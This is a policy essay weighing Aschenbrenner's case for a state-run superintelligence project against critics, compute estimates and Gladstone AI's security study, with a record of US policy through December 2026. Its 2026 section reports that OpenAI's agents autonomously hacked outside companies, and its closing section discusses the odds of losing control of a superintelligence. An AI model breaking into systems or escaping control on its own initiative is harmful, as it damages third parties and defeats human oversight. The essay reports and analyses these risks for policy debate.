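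In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give general reasons to expect delays. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from spreading those products through society, and they argue that the later stages have their own speed limits. For example, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, with different training and more autonomy for workers.

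Their other main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, since better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this process has taken more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

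They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their essay cannot refute Aschenbrenner directly. Some of their reasons for expecting slow adoption probably apply to armies too. An army has to reorganise itself around a new weapon, much as factories did around the electric motor, and soldiers have good reason to distrust a weapon that might fail. But an army at war accepts risks that no road regulator would, and its commanders can order people to change how they work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their general claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

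The defence analyst Paul Scharre addresses the military case more directly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget, that the rivalry with China is an "adoption competition" between military organisations, and that physical warfare depends on logistics. If he is right, the first country to develop superintelligence may not be the first to use it effectively in battle.

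Aschenbrenner admits that "many frictions" could slow progress, but answers that a billion superintelligent scientists could still do a lot and that robots would speed up production too. He finds annual economic growth in the tens of percent plausible, with factories making millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Manufacturing could then eventually stop being the limit. But if the industrial explosion starts gradually, as Forethought expects, factories would lag furthest behind research in the first years, when a lead of one to three years would have to be used.

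Hacking remains the exception. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the same institute, even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt AI. Scharre also expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare.

### The problem of nuclear weapons

China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while Iraq had none in 1991. An advantage like the one in the Gulf War would therefore be a decisive military advantage over China only if it also worked against those weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He says better sensors could locate mobile launchers on land and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip past enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

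As evidence that missile defence can work, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent. That was an excellent result against conventional warheads, but if the three missiles that got through had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost three cities. A first strike would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, against forces the attacker could never fully test its weapons and defences on.

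His methods also depend heavily on building and deploying sensors, drones and interceptors in huge numbers, probably while the rival watches. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, treats as an open question whether AGI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. If AGI mainly spreads those capabilities, a government would still have good reason to guard the technology, but being first would not give it dominance.

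### Security against espionage

A technology can be vital to national defence without the state running its development. Aschenbrenner argues for The Project because of what he thinks private companies cannot do, most importantly protect their secrets.

Aschenbrenner takes China seriously as a competitor. In 2024 it could already make chips with the 7-nanometre process that Nvidia used for its A100, and over the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He argues that China could outbuild American companies and steal the algorithms it lacks. American algorithms might soon give an advantage equal to a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times as large, but a spy could explain the important ideas in an hour-long call, or copy the model weights.

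Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could resist the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He thinks adequate protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in facilities built for classified material, restrictions on leaving the job, and physical defence of the data centres. He writes that, in a sense, "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project".

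If AI progress were slower, the risk of theft would remain, but a theft would do less damage and companies would have longer to improve their defences. At today's pace, a rival that steals a system one year ahead of its own gains one year of progress. If progress were ten times faster, the same theft would gain it what now takes ten years. The security argument therefore gets much of its urgency from the speed of progress, even though it seems independent of it.

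Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that secrecy can achieve much. They argue that the core techniques of AI are well known and that hostile states can match the most advanced systems within months. If AI progresses at ordinary speed, a lead of a few months would hardly justify rebuilding an industry. Aschenbrenner could answer that a few months' lead would matter as much as years during an intelligence explosion, but that answer depends on the speed premise.

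The threat of espionage also doesn't fully justify his remedy, since the government could require several separate companies to adopt every measure on his list. Espionage is a reason to merge them only if one site is much easier to protect than several.

### Who commands a superintelligence

Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive should control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He thinks the head of an AI company could plausibly overthrow the US government. The executive wouldn't need loyal staff, because by then AI would be doing most of the staff's work. He also says internal controls are so poor that an unvetted employee might take control without anyone noticing.

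He prefers the government's chain of command because it has a track record. The US armed forces could already seize power or kill most of the population, but courts, elections, laws and officers who would refuse illegal orders have long kept that power in check. He says that special governance structures at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to take him back within days.

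The record he relies on comes from a world where rulers need people to carry out their orders. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police who obey perfectly, which would end the risk of coups and rebellions. The same technology would weaken the American safeguard of officers who refuse illegal orders. Restraining a president with an obedient automated army would require checks that have never been tested in the constitution's history. Aschenbrenner asks how the project's checks and balances would work and complains that scarcely anyone has studied the question.

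This reason would still partly hold if progress were slower. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2045, people would have good reason to object to a private individual commanding it. But one company could hardly get far enough ahead to overthrow a government if its competitors were only months behind and progress had not sped up. Legislators would also have years to decide who may control such systems, and they could place military uses under public command while companies kept developing the technology.

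### Safety decisions and the international situation

To show why safety calls for central authority, Aschenbrenner imagines someone having to decide, in the middle of an intelligence explosion, whether to start the next training run. Tests of whether the latest AI system will behave as intended are ambiguous. There are warning signs that the next system could go wrong, and a three-month delay would help researchers find out. Then intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead on its own.

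A government would have intelligence reports that a company in that position would lack, and it could make the company's American competitors wait. But officials would find ambiguous test results just as hard to interpret as the company would. The government could also stop every company at once under a law that let it halt training, without owning or merging any of them.

This reason depends on speed more than Aschenbrenner's other three. If two years passed between one generation of AI and the next, a regulator could require tests, wait for the results and consult outside experts. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation may be appropriate in that case.

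His remaining reason is that somebody must manage the international consequences. The government would have to defend data centres against sabotage or attack, protect infrastructure from superhuman hacking, and stop hostile states and terrorists from acquiring the technology. He proposes an inner alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear research. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would add industrial capacity. A wider group of countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits in return for agreeing not to build superintelligence themselves, as countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

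The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. If AI compresses a century of progress into a few years, Aschenbrenner's plan requires diplomats to work many times faster than that. He thinks treaties would fail early on anyway, because countries could too easily break out of them, so he would negotiate only once an American victory was clear. Slower progress would make the diplomacy easier and much less urgent.

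Kapoor and Narayanan raise a more basic difficulty. Nuclear agreements were enormously costly to enforce, even though they could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, they argue, so a ban on its spread would erode constantly and governments would need ever stricter controls to maintain it. The Pennsylvania collection also describes traditional arms control as unsuitable for AGI and proposes new models, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

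Companies cannot sign treaties or shoot down missiles, so diplomacy and defence fall to the state however fast AI advances. But a government can handle both for an industry it does not run.

### What exceptional powers would cost

Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary. It acts before the expected harm has occurred, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

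The Project clearly has the first two. Aschenbrenner wants it to begin a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, and it would bind companies mostly because of what spies, rivals or future systems might do. Whether it has the third depends on how it comes about. He expects Congress to approve the money, which would give the project a democratic basis, but a president could also start it under emergency powers.

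They recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Software companies dealt with earlier waves of computer attacks by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and installing fixes faster. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help whichever country or company is ahead. They would do little, however, if a rival could gain twenty years of military technology in two, which Aschenbrenner believes and the advocates of resilience do not.

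Both sides have a low opinion of the federal government. Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure for the government's failure to invest in resilience, and they suspect that drastic action by the president appeals to people partly because it is easier. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". Such a government would be poorly suited to run the Project, which needs competent officials within a few years.

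### A joint venture that companies join "voluntarily"

Aschenbrenner allows that the state might nationalize the laboratories, but he expects a joint venture, which he calls "a more suave orchestration". He imagines the leading AI companies "voluntarily" agreeing to merge (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

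Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, companies would return to the civilian market once the most dangerous period had passed. He points out that a government project produced the first nuclear chain reaction, and that private nuclear power followed. He also expects open models to survive, a couple of years behind the most advanced ones.

However, the Manhattan Project began with a technology that had no customers, whereas AI companies already sell their best systems to businesses and the public. A government that reserved the most advanced AI for defence would have to halt or divide a large commercial business. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, where accidents do most of their damage at home.

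The flexible form also makes his forecast hard to test. He writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": the project will come, whether anyone likes it or not. (The same chapter calls it the only sane option, so he is recommending it as well.) If any close relationship between the government and AI companies counted as The Project, he could hardly be wrong. But his account includes details that anyone could observe:

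- the leading laboratories merge;
- a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location;
- public money pays for the computing cluster;
- the government has final command.

Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". The intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

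### The record up to December 2026

The project that sounds most like Aschenbrenner's is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science with AI, using the Department of Energy's national laboratories and their data. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), leading developers have committed to contribute $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the government for the project. That is about one four-hundredth of the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster Aschenbrenner foresees. Genesis also leaves the companies in control of building AI.

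In early 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic had a dispute over what the military could do with the company's systems. Aschenbrenner thinks a government chain of command should prevent this kind of conflict. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence systems. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as a worrying example of state control. The designation shows that officials can put heavy pressure on a laboratory, but excluding a company from defence work is close to the opposite of absorbing it into a defence project.

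The 2026 order on reviewing AI models before release was a step towards oversight. While it was still a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to involve voluntary commitments from the companies. They considered that a fairly mild intervention and thought it could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. The companies still decide the direction of research under such a review.

A serious warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies on their own. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the AI company they attacked. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier". Aschenbrenner had predicted that a frightening demonstration, perhaps AI "autonomously hacking critical systems", would help bring about The Project, and the incident happened roughly when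 he expected.

The government responded with the White House Accord of September 2026. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed among other things to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The Associated Press described the agreement as voluntary and effectively self-policing (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

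The Accord sets deadlines, which administration officials met the companies to discuss on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The monitoring should ensure, among other things, that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. These duties fall on separate companies with separate boards, so the Accord resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023 far more than the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner expected to follow them.

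On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The order brings Aschenbrenner's favourite word into government language but applies it to AI of every kind.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Despite its military-sounding name, it is a task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Financial Express'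 *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not work as an AI research laboratory.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote in mid-October that the Force had told laboratories to report incidents. The Force is also to consider how the government could respond better under its existing powers. It gives the White House one place to coordinate policy, headed by the country's chief intelligence official. This is the closest thing in the record to the chain of command Aschenbrenner wants, although the Force does not command researchers or build systems.

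The Justice Department has created a task force that is relevant to Aschenbrenner's worry about espionage. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases in which foreign states misuse AI. Prosecutors can deter some thieves and punish others, but they do not provide the guarded buildings, vetted staff and protected networks that he thinks would keep the weights safe.

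None of these measures meets any of the four observable conditions in his forecast. Most are among the lighter forms of government involvement. The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not yet failed. Aschenbrenner warned that the US government would act late and then suddenly. He compares this to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than 10 percent of GDP. However, a merged laboratory would take longer to set up than Congress took to approve emergency spending.

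The events of 2026 count against Aschenbrenner's account of what would trigger the project. He assumed that once people became frightened of AI, they would want the state to build it first. Townhall cites a September poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Townhall itself proposes that the president have companies devote at least 75 percent of their computing power to serving customers and researchers, which would leave less for AI that improves itself. But fear of losing to China can push a government the other way. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to Aschenbrenner's view.

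*The Path of Most Resistance*, another paper from the University of Pennsylvania, suggests one reason alarm may not lead to strong controls. It groups AGI with information technologies, which have intangible harms and ambiguous uses. Leaders feel less urgency to control these technologies, especially when control could mean giving up a national advantage. A nuclear test clearly shows what the weapon does, but officials can interpret a hacking incident as a software failure, a crime or a warning about superintelligence.

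Nationalization has at least become a subject of public debate. Altman spoke about it in early 2026, and that November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urged the American left to demand the seizure of the AI companies. Ackerman objects to the power of the companies' owners and to the companies' growing ties with the security state, whereas Aschenbrenner wants those ties to be closer.

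The Super Intelligence Force is due to report in February 2027 and could recommend a larger federal role. The Manhattan Project took 26 months to go from the first meeting of its uranium committee to a full-scale effort. Twenty-six months from October 2026 is December 2028, the last month of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

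## The US–China Commission and Gladstone AI

Five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. The recommendation is the first of 32 in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for.

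In April 2025 the firm Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of what such a programme would have to defend itself against. The Harrises see the same rivalry with China as the Commission, which wants money and priority for AI companies so that they can move faster. But the Harrises would secure the laboratories first, because they think that faster progress in badly guarded ones would help China at least as much as it helped the United States.

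### What the Commission asked for

The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they would surpass the best human minds at every task. AGI usually means matching people, but surpassing the best of them at everything is close to superintelligence. In a rapid intelligence explosion, the two might be only months apart, so confusing them would hardly matter. If progress were slower, Congress would not know when the programme had reached its goal.

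The Commission proposes that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally approves spending one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build a power plant or data centre to fill a government order. The Commission also proposes that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority ratings in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others, so the programme could get scarce transformers or chips first.

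The recommendation does not specify a sum or the form of the programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, and that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. He said the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

Although the recommendation calls for a "Manhattan Project", its measures could be carried out through an ordinary procurement programme. The government would be a very large customer, but the companies would not have to merge and their researchers could stay where they were. The recommendation does not mention guarding model weights, testing systems for safety or deciding who commands the result, which were Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a state project.

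### The evidence on speed and on China

A race to AGI makes sense only if AGI is fairly near and the winner gains something lasting. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues generally that an early lead in important technologies shifts the balance of power and brings economic benefits for decades, especially where being first is itself an advantage. But it makes this argument in a chapter that also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The Commission recommends a Manhattan Project only for AGI, while for biotechnology it asks for significant federal investment.

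The speed premise could explain the difference, since a head start would matter more with a technology that accelerates its own development than with a better battery. The Commission at most assumes this premise and doesn't argue for it. Its key findings on AI contain no date for AGI, no forecast of AI systems doing AI research and no estimate of how long a lead would last. The journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the full 793 pages, all in passages recommending the race.

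In the Commission's findings, China was a determined competitor but behind on most measures. The Commission judged that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and cloud services and, together with its allies, in advanced chips. Each country had some advantages in data. China was advancing rapidly and wanted AI for economic growth and for military uses such as autonomous vehicles and battlefield decisions, but it was having "mixed success". These findings support export controls and steady investment at least as well as they support a crash programme.

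Lovely published his criticism the day the report came out, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in his newsletter, Obsolete. He called the evidence "threadbare". He was responding in particular to Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir and who had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found nothing in the report to support that claim, and Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

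Helberg had also defended the recommendation to Reuters on historical grounds, saying that countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a reason to want AGI first whatever China intends, so Lovely's objection doesn't apply to it. But it is a much weaker reason to hurry. A country ahead of a rival that isn't racing has time to spend a year on security or safety, so China's intentions directly affect how fast the United States should go.

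Lovely notes that China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030, but that its target for the size of the industry, 1 trillion yuan, was only a little more optimistic than later market forecasts. He takes this as a sign of normal industrial ambition. He also cites a Communist Party document of July 2024 that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely admits that official statements deserve some suspicion. The plan is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024 because it came out five years before ChatGPT.

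He objects that the Commission asked for a race without showing that there was one, though he does not claim to know that China wasn't racing. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped justify a large military build-up. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

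Lovely also found technical mistakes. The report refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a "closed model" when it is a company. These errors are a reason to distrust the Commission's judgement of what AGI is and how near it might be, but they are not evidence about what China is doing.

The commissioners may have known more than they published. They received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. But readers can't give much weight to evidence that might exist, especially for a proposal to spend public money on a race.

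*America's Superintelligence Project* lists several more signs of Chinese ambition from the following months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many important tests. DeepSeek reportedly made some employees hand in their passports, and local officials reportedly told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Within days of the Stargate announcement, China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI. The Harrises value this at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, although it was worth about $137 billion at the exchange rate. The adjustment is reasonable for wages and buildings but exaggerates how many foreign chips the money could buy. These events suggest that the Chinese government regards AI as a strategic industry. They don't show whether its leaders were aiming at AGI, and they happened too late to have been the Commission's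 reason.

### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how large a model such a project could train. It assumes that the government starts the project, pools private companies' computing power and spends the same share of GDP as earlier national projects did at their peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo programme at 0.8 percent, equivalent to $244 billion.

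They measure the result in FLOP, the number of basic calculations it takes to train a model. With the Apollo budget for three years, the estimate goes roughly like this:

- After other costs, about $195 billion a year is left for hardware.
- Each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, so three years of spending buys as much as $780 billion would at first-year prices.
- A dollar buys 22 billion calculations a second, or 44 billion at lower numerical precision. Chips reach about 40 percent of that in practice.
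- Over 100 days, the whole fleet performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

A second estimate, based on projected sales of Nvidia chips, gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 needed and about 500 times as much as the largest training run before their article. A training run of that size would put the project around two years ahead of the existing trend.

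Very little of this gain would come from public money. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling the companies' computing power would alone give the project four or five times what the largest existing project has, a gain of about a year. Much of the rest seems to come from using nearly all the pooled chips for a single training run, because the budget of $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. Cutting the budget to the Manhattan Project's share would halve the size of the run. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as in Epoch's trend, that would set the project back six months.

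Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is six times the Manhattan figure and three times the Apollo figure. Not all of it is for AI, and the companies need much of the equipment to serve customers. Even so, a government that added $122 billion would increase the total by only about a sixth.

Besides money, the state can offer priority for a project's orders. Berg and Ho estimate that their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They think gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government used the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. The Commission's DX rating is a priority of this kind, and it might speed up a project more than the money would.

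Pooling the chips would help most, but the Commission did not ask for it. If the government only signed contracts with several competing companies, each would keep training its own models on its own chips. Pooling would also have a drawback: during those 100 days, a project with nearly all its chips in one training run would have few left for experiments or automated researchers, and the forecast of explosive progress depends on both.

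Berg and Ho mention further obstacles. The government might start the project because of a war over Taiwan, which would interrupt the supply of chips. Orders on this scale could also raise prices. And engineers usually run a series of smaller trials before a very large training run, which takes time regardless of funding.

### What Gladstone investigated

The Harrises spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, researchers and executives at AI companies, constitutional lawyers, and data centre designers and builders. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who looked for ways to attack it. Nearly all the interviewees are anonymous, and the public version blacks out many passages. Both precautions are understandable, but they prevent readers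 from checking most of the evidence. People who spent their careers breaking into places may also give more weight to weaknesses than to the difficulty of exploiting them.

The Harrises conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. A researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". A former OpenAI researcher said that serious flaws in the protection of model weights went unfixed for months after staff reported them. Others told the Harrises that a single idea about algorithms might make training ten times cheaper, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

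Public cases of attempted and successful theft, including an engineer who took AI secrets from Google, make some penetration likely. The Harrises advise the government to assume that China knows *all* the companies' algorithmic secrets. That is a much stronger claim, and it rests mainly on the judgement of anonymous former officials. It is still a sensible planning assumption, since a government that prepares for the worst loses less if its assumption is wrong.

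In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected that the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories might help bring about a government project. The Harrises think such a discovery would show that the United States was not ahead, because "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose". Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies are not allowed to, so an advance at a private laboratory might reach the Chinese military before it reached the Pentagon.

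This goes too far, because a thief who copies the weights doesn't get the chips. The Harrises acknowledge in a footnote that the United States could keep an overall lead after a theft if it had more computing power to run the stolen model. The speed premise makes that advantage more important, since the country with more chips can run more automated researchers. DeepSeek's success is also a problem for their argument. They credit the company with three techniques that together made training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them. If Chinese researchers can find improvements this large themselves, keeping American ideas secret will protect only part of the lead.

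The Harrises worry as much about sabotage as about theft. They report that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months, partly because replacement parts are slow to arrive. A cheap addition to the building would stop the simplest attacks of this kind. Sabotage could also lead to theft, because a project that lost its secure site would have to stop work or move to a less secure one.

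The supply chain adds further risks. China makes many of the electrical and cooling components in American data centres and is the only supplier of some. It could tamper with these components or deliver them late. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and does nearly all the packaging, the step that joins the parts of a chip together, so a Chinese invasion would cut off most of the supply.

### A deadline set by construction times

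The Harrises expect training runs that could lead to superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2028. To find out when protection would have to begin, they work backwards from there:

| Task | Time it would take |
|---|---|
| Protect a laboratory against most operations by the leading cyber powers | 1.5 to 2 years, with a massive investment |
| Build a large data centre | Well over a year |
| Build a large gas-fired power plant | 5 to 7 years, or just over 2 with faster permits and supplies |
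| Move critical supply chains out of China | Years |

The estimate for laboratories comes from one security expert and refers to the fourth of five security levels proposed by RAND, a research organisation. The fifth level, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, would almost certainly require new buildings. Several teams were studying whether existing data centres could be upgraded to that level, and their preliminary answer was no.

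So if superintelligence might arrive in 2027, the secure site had to be under construction in 2025. The Harrises wrote that the country might need to break ground "within the next few months". The date comes entirely from the speed premise. If superintelligence arrived in 2040, an equally secure site would take just as long to build, but construction could wait until the late 2030s, and choosing the design now would be foolish.

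The forecast relies on what people inside the companies said. In early 2025, AI researchers said that AI agents would be able to automate most software engineering within a year, and that AI was already writing as much as half of the code at their laboratory. Anthropic's figures for AI-written code start lower, at a few percent in January 2025, and rise to over 80 percent by May 2026. The insiders were right about the direction but probably too early on the date, and an error of a year or two is large for a three-year plan.

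Acting on such a forecast is also politically difficult. The Harrises expect Congress to fund a project of this size only after AI has shown abilities that obviously resemble weapons of mass destruction, and they think that by then it would be too late to build a secure one. A government must therefore either spend heavily before the evidence arrives or improvise protection afterwards. The Harrises want to begin with small prototypes, even single chips, which would cost little if the forecast proved wrong and which security teams could attack and improve before anyone builds at full scale.

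### What they propose and what survives slower progress

*America's Superintelligence Project* describes a partnership between the government and the AI companies, with new data centres far from cities and faster, more thorough staff vetting. The project's first task would be to delay China's progress, partly through tighter export controls. The government would list the foreign companies that may buy advanced equipment, instead of those that may not. The second task would be to secure American research. The project would push ahead towards superintelligence only after these two tasks.

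The Harrises believe defence alone would fail, so intelligence officers would carry out operations against rival projects from the start. The public version withholds most details of these operations. The Harrises accept that the operations could provoke retaliation but argue that the present course is dangerous too, because a rival won't watch passively while an American company approaches superintelligence.

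They say that much of the spending would pay off even if superintelligence were decades away. They point out that businesses already want more AI than existing data centres can supply, and compare the investment to the fibre-optic cables laid during the dot-com boom, which later carried the growth of the internet. But very fast progress would make some of their advice pointless. If superintelligence arrived within about two years, the United States probably already had enough chips to train it, and new factories would open too late to matter.

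Their proposals therefore respond to speed in different ways:

| Proposal | If superintelligence is about two years away | If it is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Share intelligence about threats, repair known flaws, protect whistleblowers | Needed at once | Still worthwhile |
| Build a new site secure against major powers | Needed at once, and possibly too late | Can wait for better designs |
| Make components and package chips in the United States | Mostly too late | Useful for ordinary business |
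| Sabotage Chinese AI projects | At its most tempting | Hard to justify, given the risk of escalation |
| Decide who commands a superintelligence | Urgent | Can go through normal legislation |

The cheapest measures are the easiest to justify without a belief in superintelligence. Someone who doubts it can still want companies to fix security flaws that their own staff have reported. The case for covert attacks on another country's laboratories, by contrast, depends almost completely on the belief that a short lead could be permanent.

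Strict vetting would exclude some of the best researchers, however quickly it was done. A senior researcher at a leading laboratory told the Harrises that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers described how China pressures people with relatives there, including some US citizens. Many of those excluded would be rejected because of their families rather than anything they had done, and the Harrises expect constitutional objections. They suggest expanding an existing programme that lets national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access.

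Security also slows down the people who remain. The Harrises concede that falling behind because of cumbersome rules would be as bad as falling behind because of theft. They want the government to support tools that make secure work easier. They also expect many researchers to accept remote sites and surveillance because those researchers see their work as a calling.

### Doubts about running such a project

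Most of the energy, defence and security specialists who spoke to the Harrises, including people inside the government, did not think the government would run such a project well day to day. They said that AI changes too fast and that the work requires committing money and talent quickly. The Harrises would therefore limit the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Private companies would still do the research.

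The Harrises think that if one department oversaw the project, it would have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secret research and nuclear materials. But the department told them in December 2024 that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power in one place over the next couple of years. People who were installing gas turbines for data centres put the figure at three to five gigawatts. The Harrises guess that the officials were considering only low-carbon sources.

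They also doubt that the government could pay for everything. In early 2025, the large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion that year, almost a fifth of the federal money that Congress allocates annually. The $725 billion they planned to spend in 2026 would be about two fifths. The Harrises propose that private investors keep funding AI development and receive the profits from any model the project can safely sell, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. The Commission's plan is nearly the opposite, since it gives public money to the companies to speed up development.

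Such an arrangement would give investors a reason to press for early sales, and officials would have to resist that pressure. The Harrises acknowledge that the largest companies could shape the rules in their own favour. They want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to approve major decisions jointly, and they want overseers to speak directly with researchers instead of relying on what executives pass on.

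The Harrises' greatest doubt is whether anyone could control a superintelligence. They discussed this with 12 current and former researchers at leading AI companies, whose estimates of the chance of losing control typically ranged from 10 to 80 percent. Twelve people are too few to establish a probability, and the wide range mostly shows how little they agree. The Harrises say they are optimistic that control is achievable for the purposes of the project, but they want the project to be able to halt development if the evidence turns against them. They argue that better intelligence about Chinese progress might even give the United States the option of not building superintelligence.

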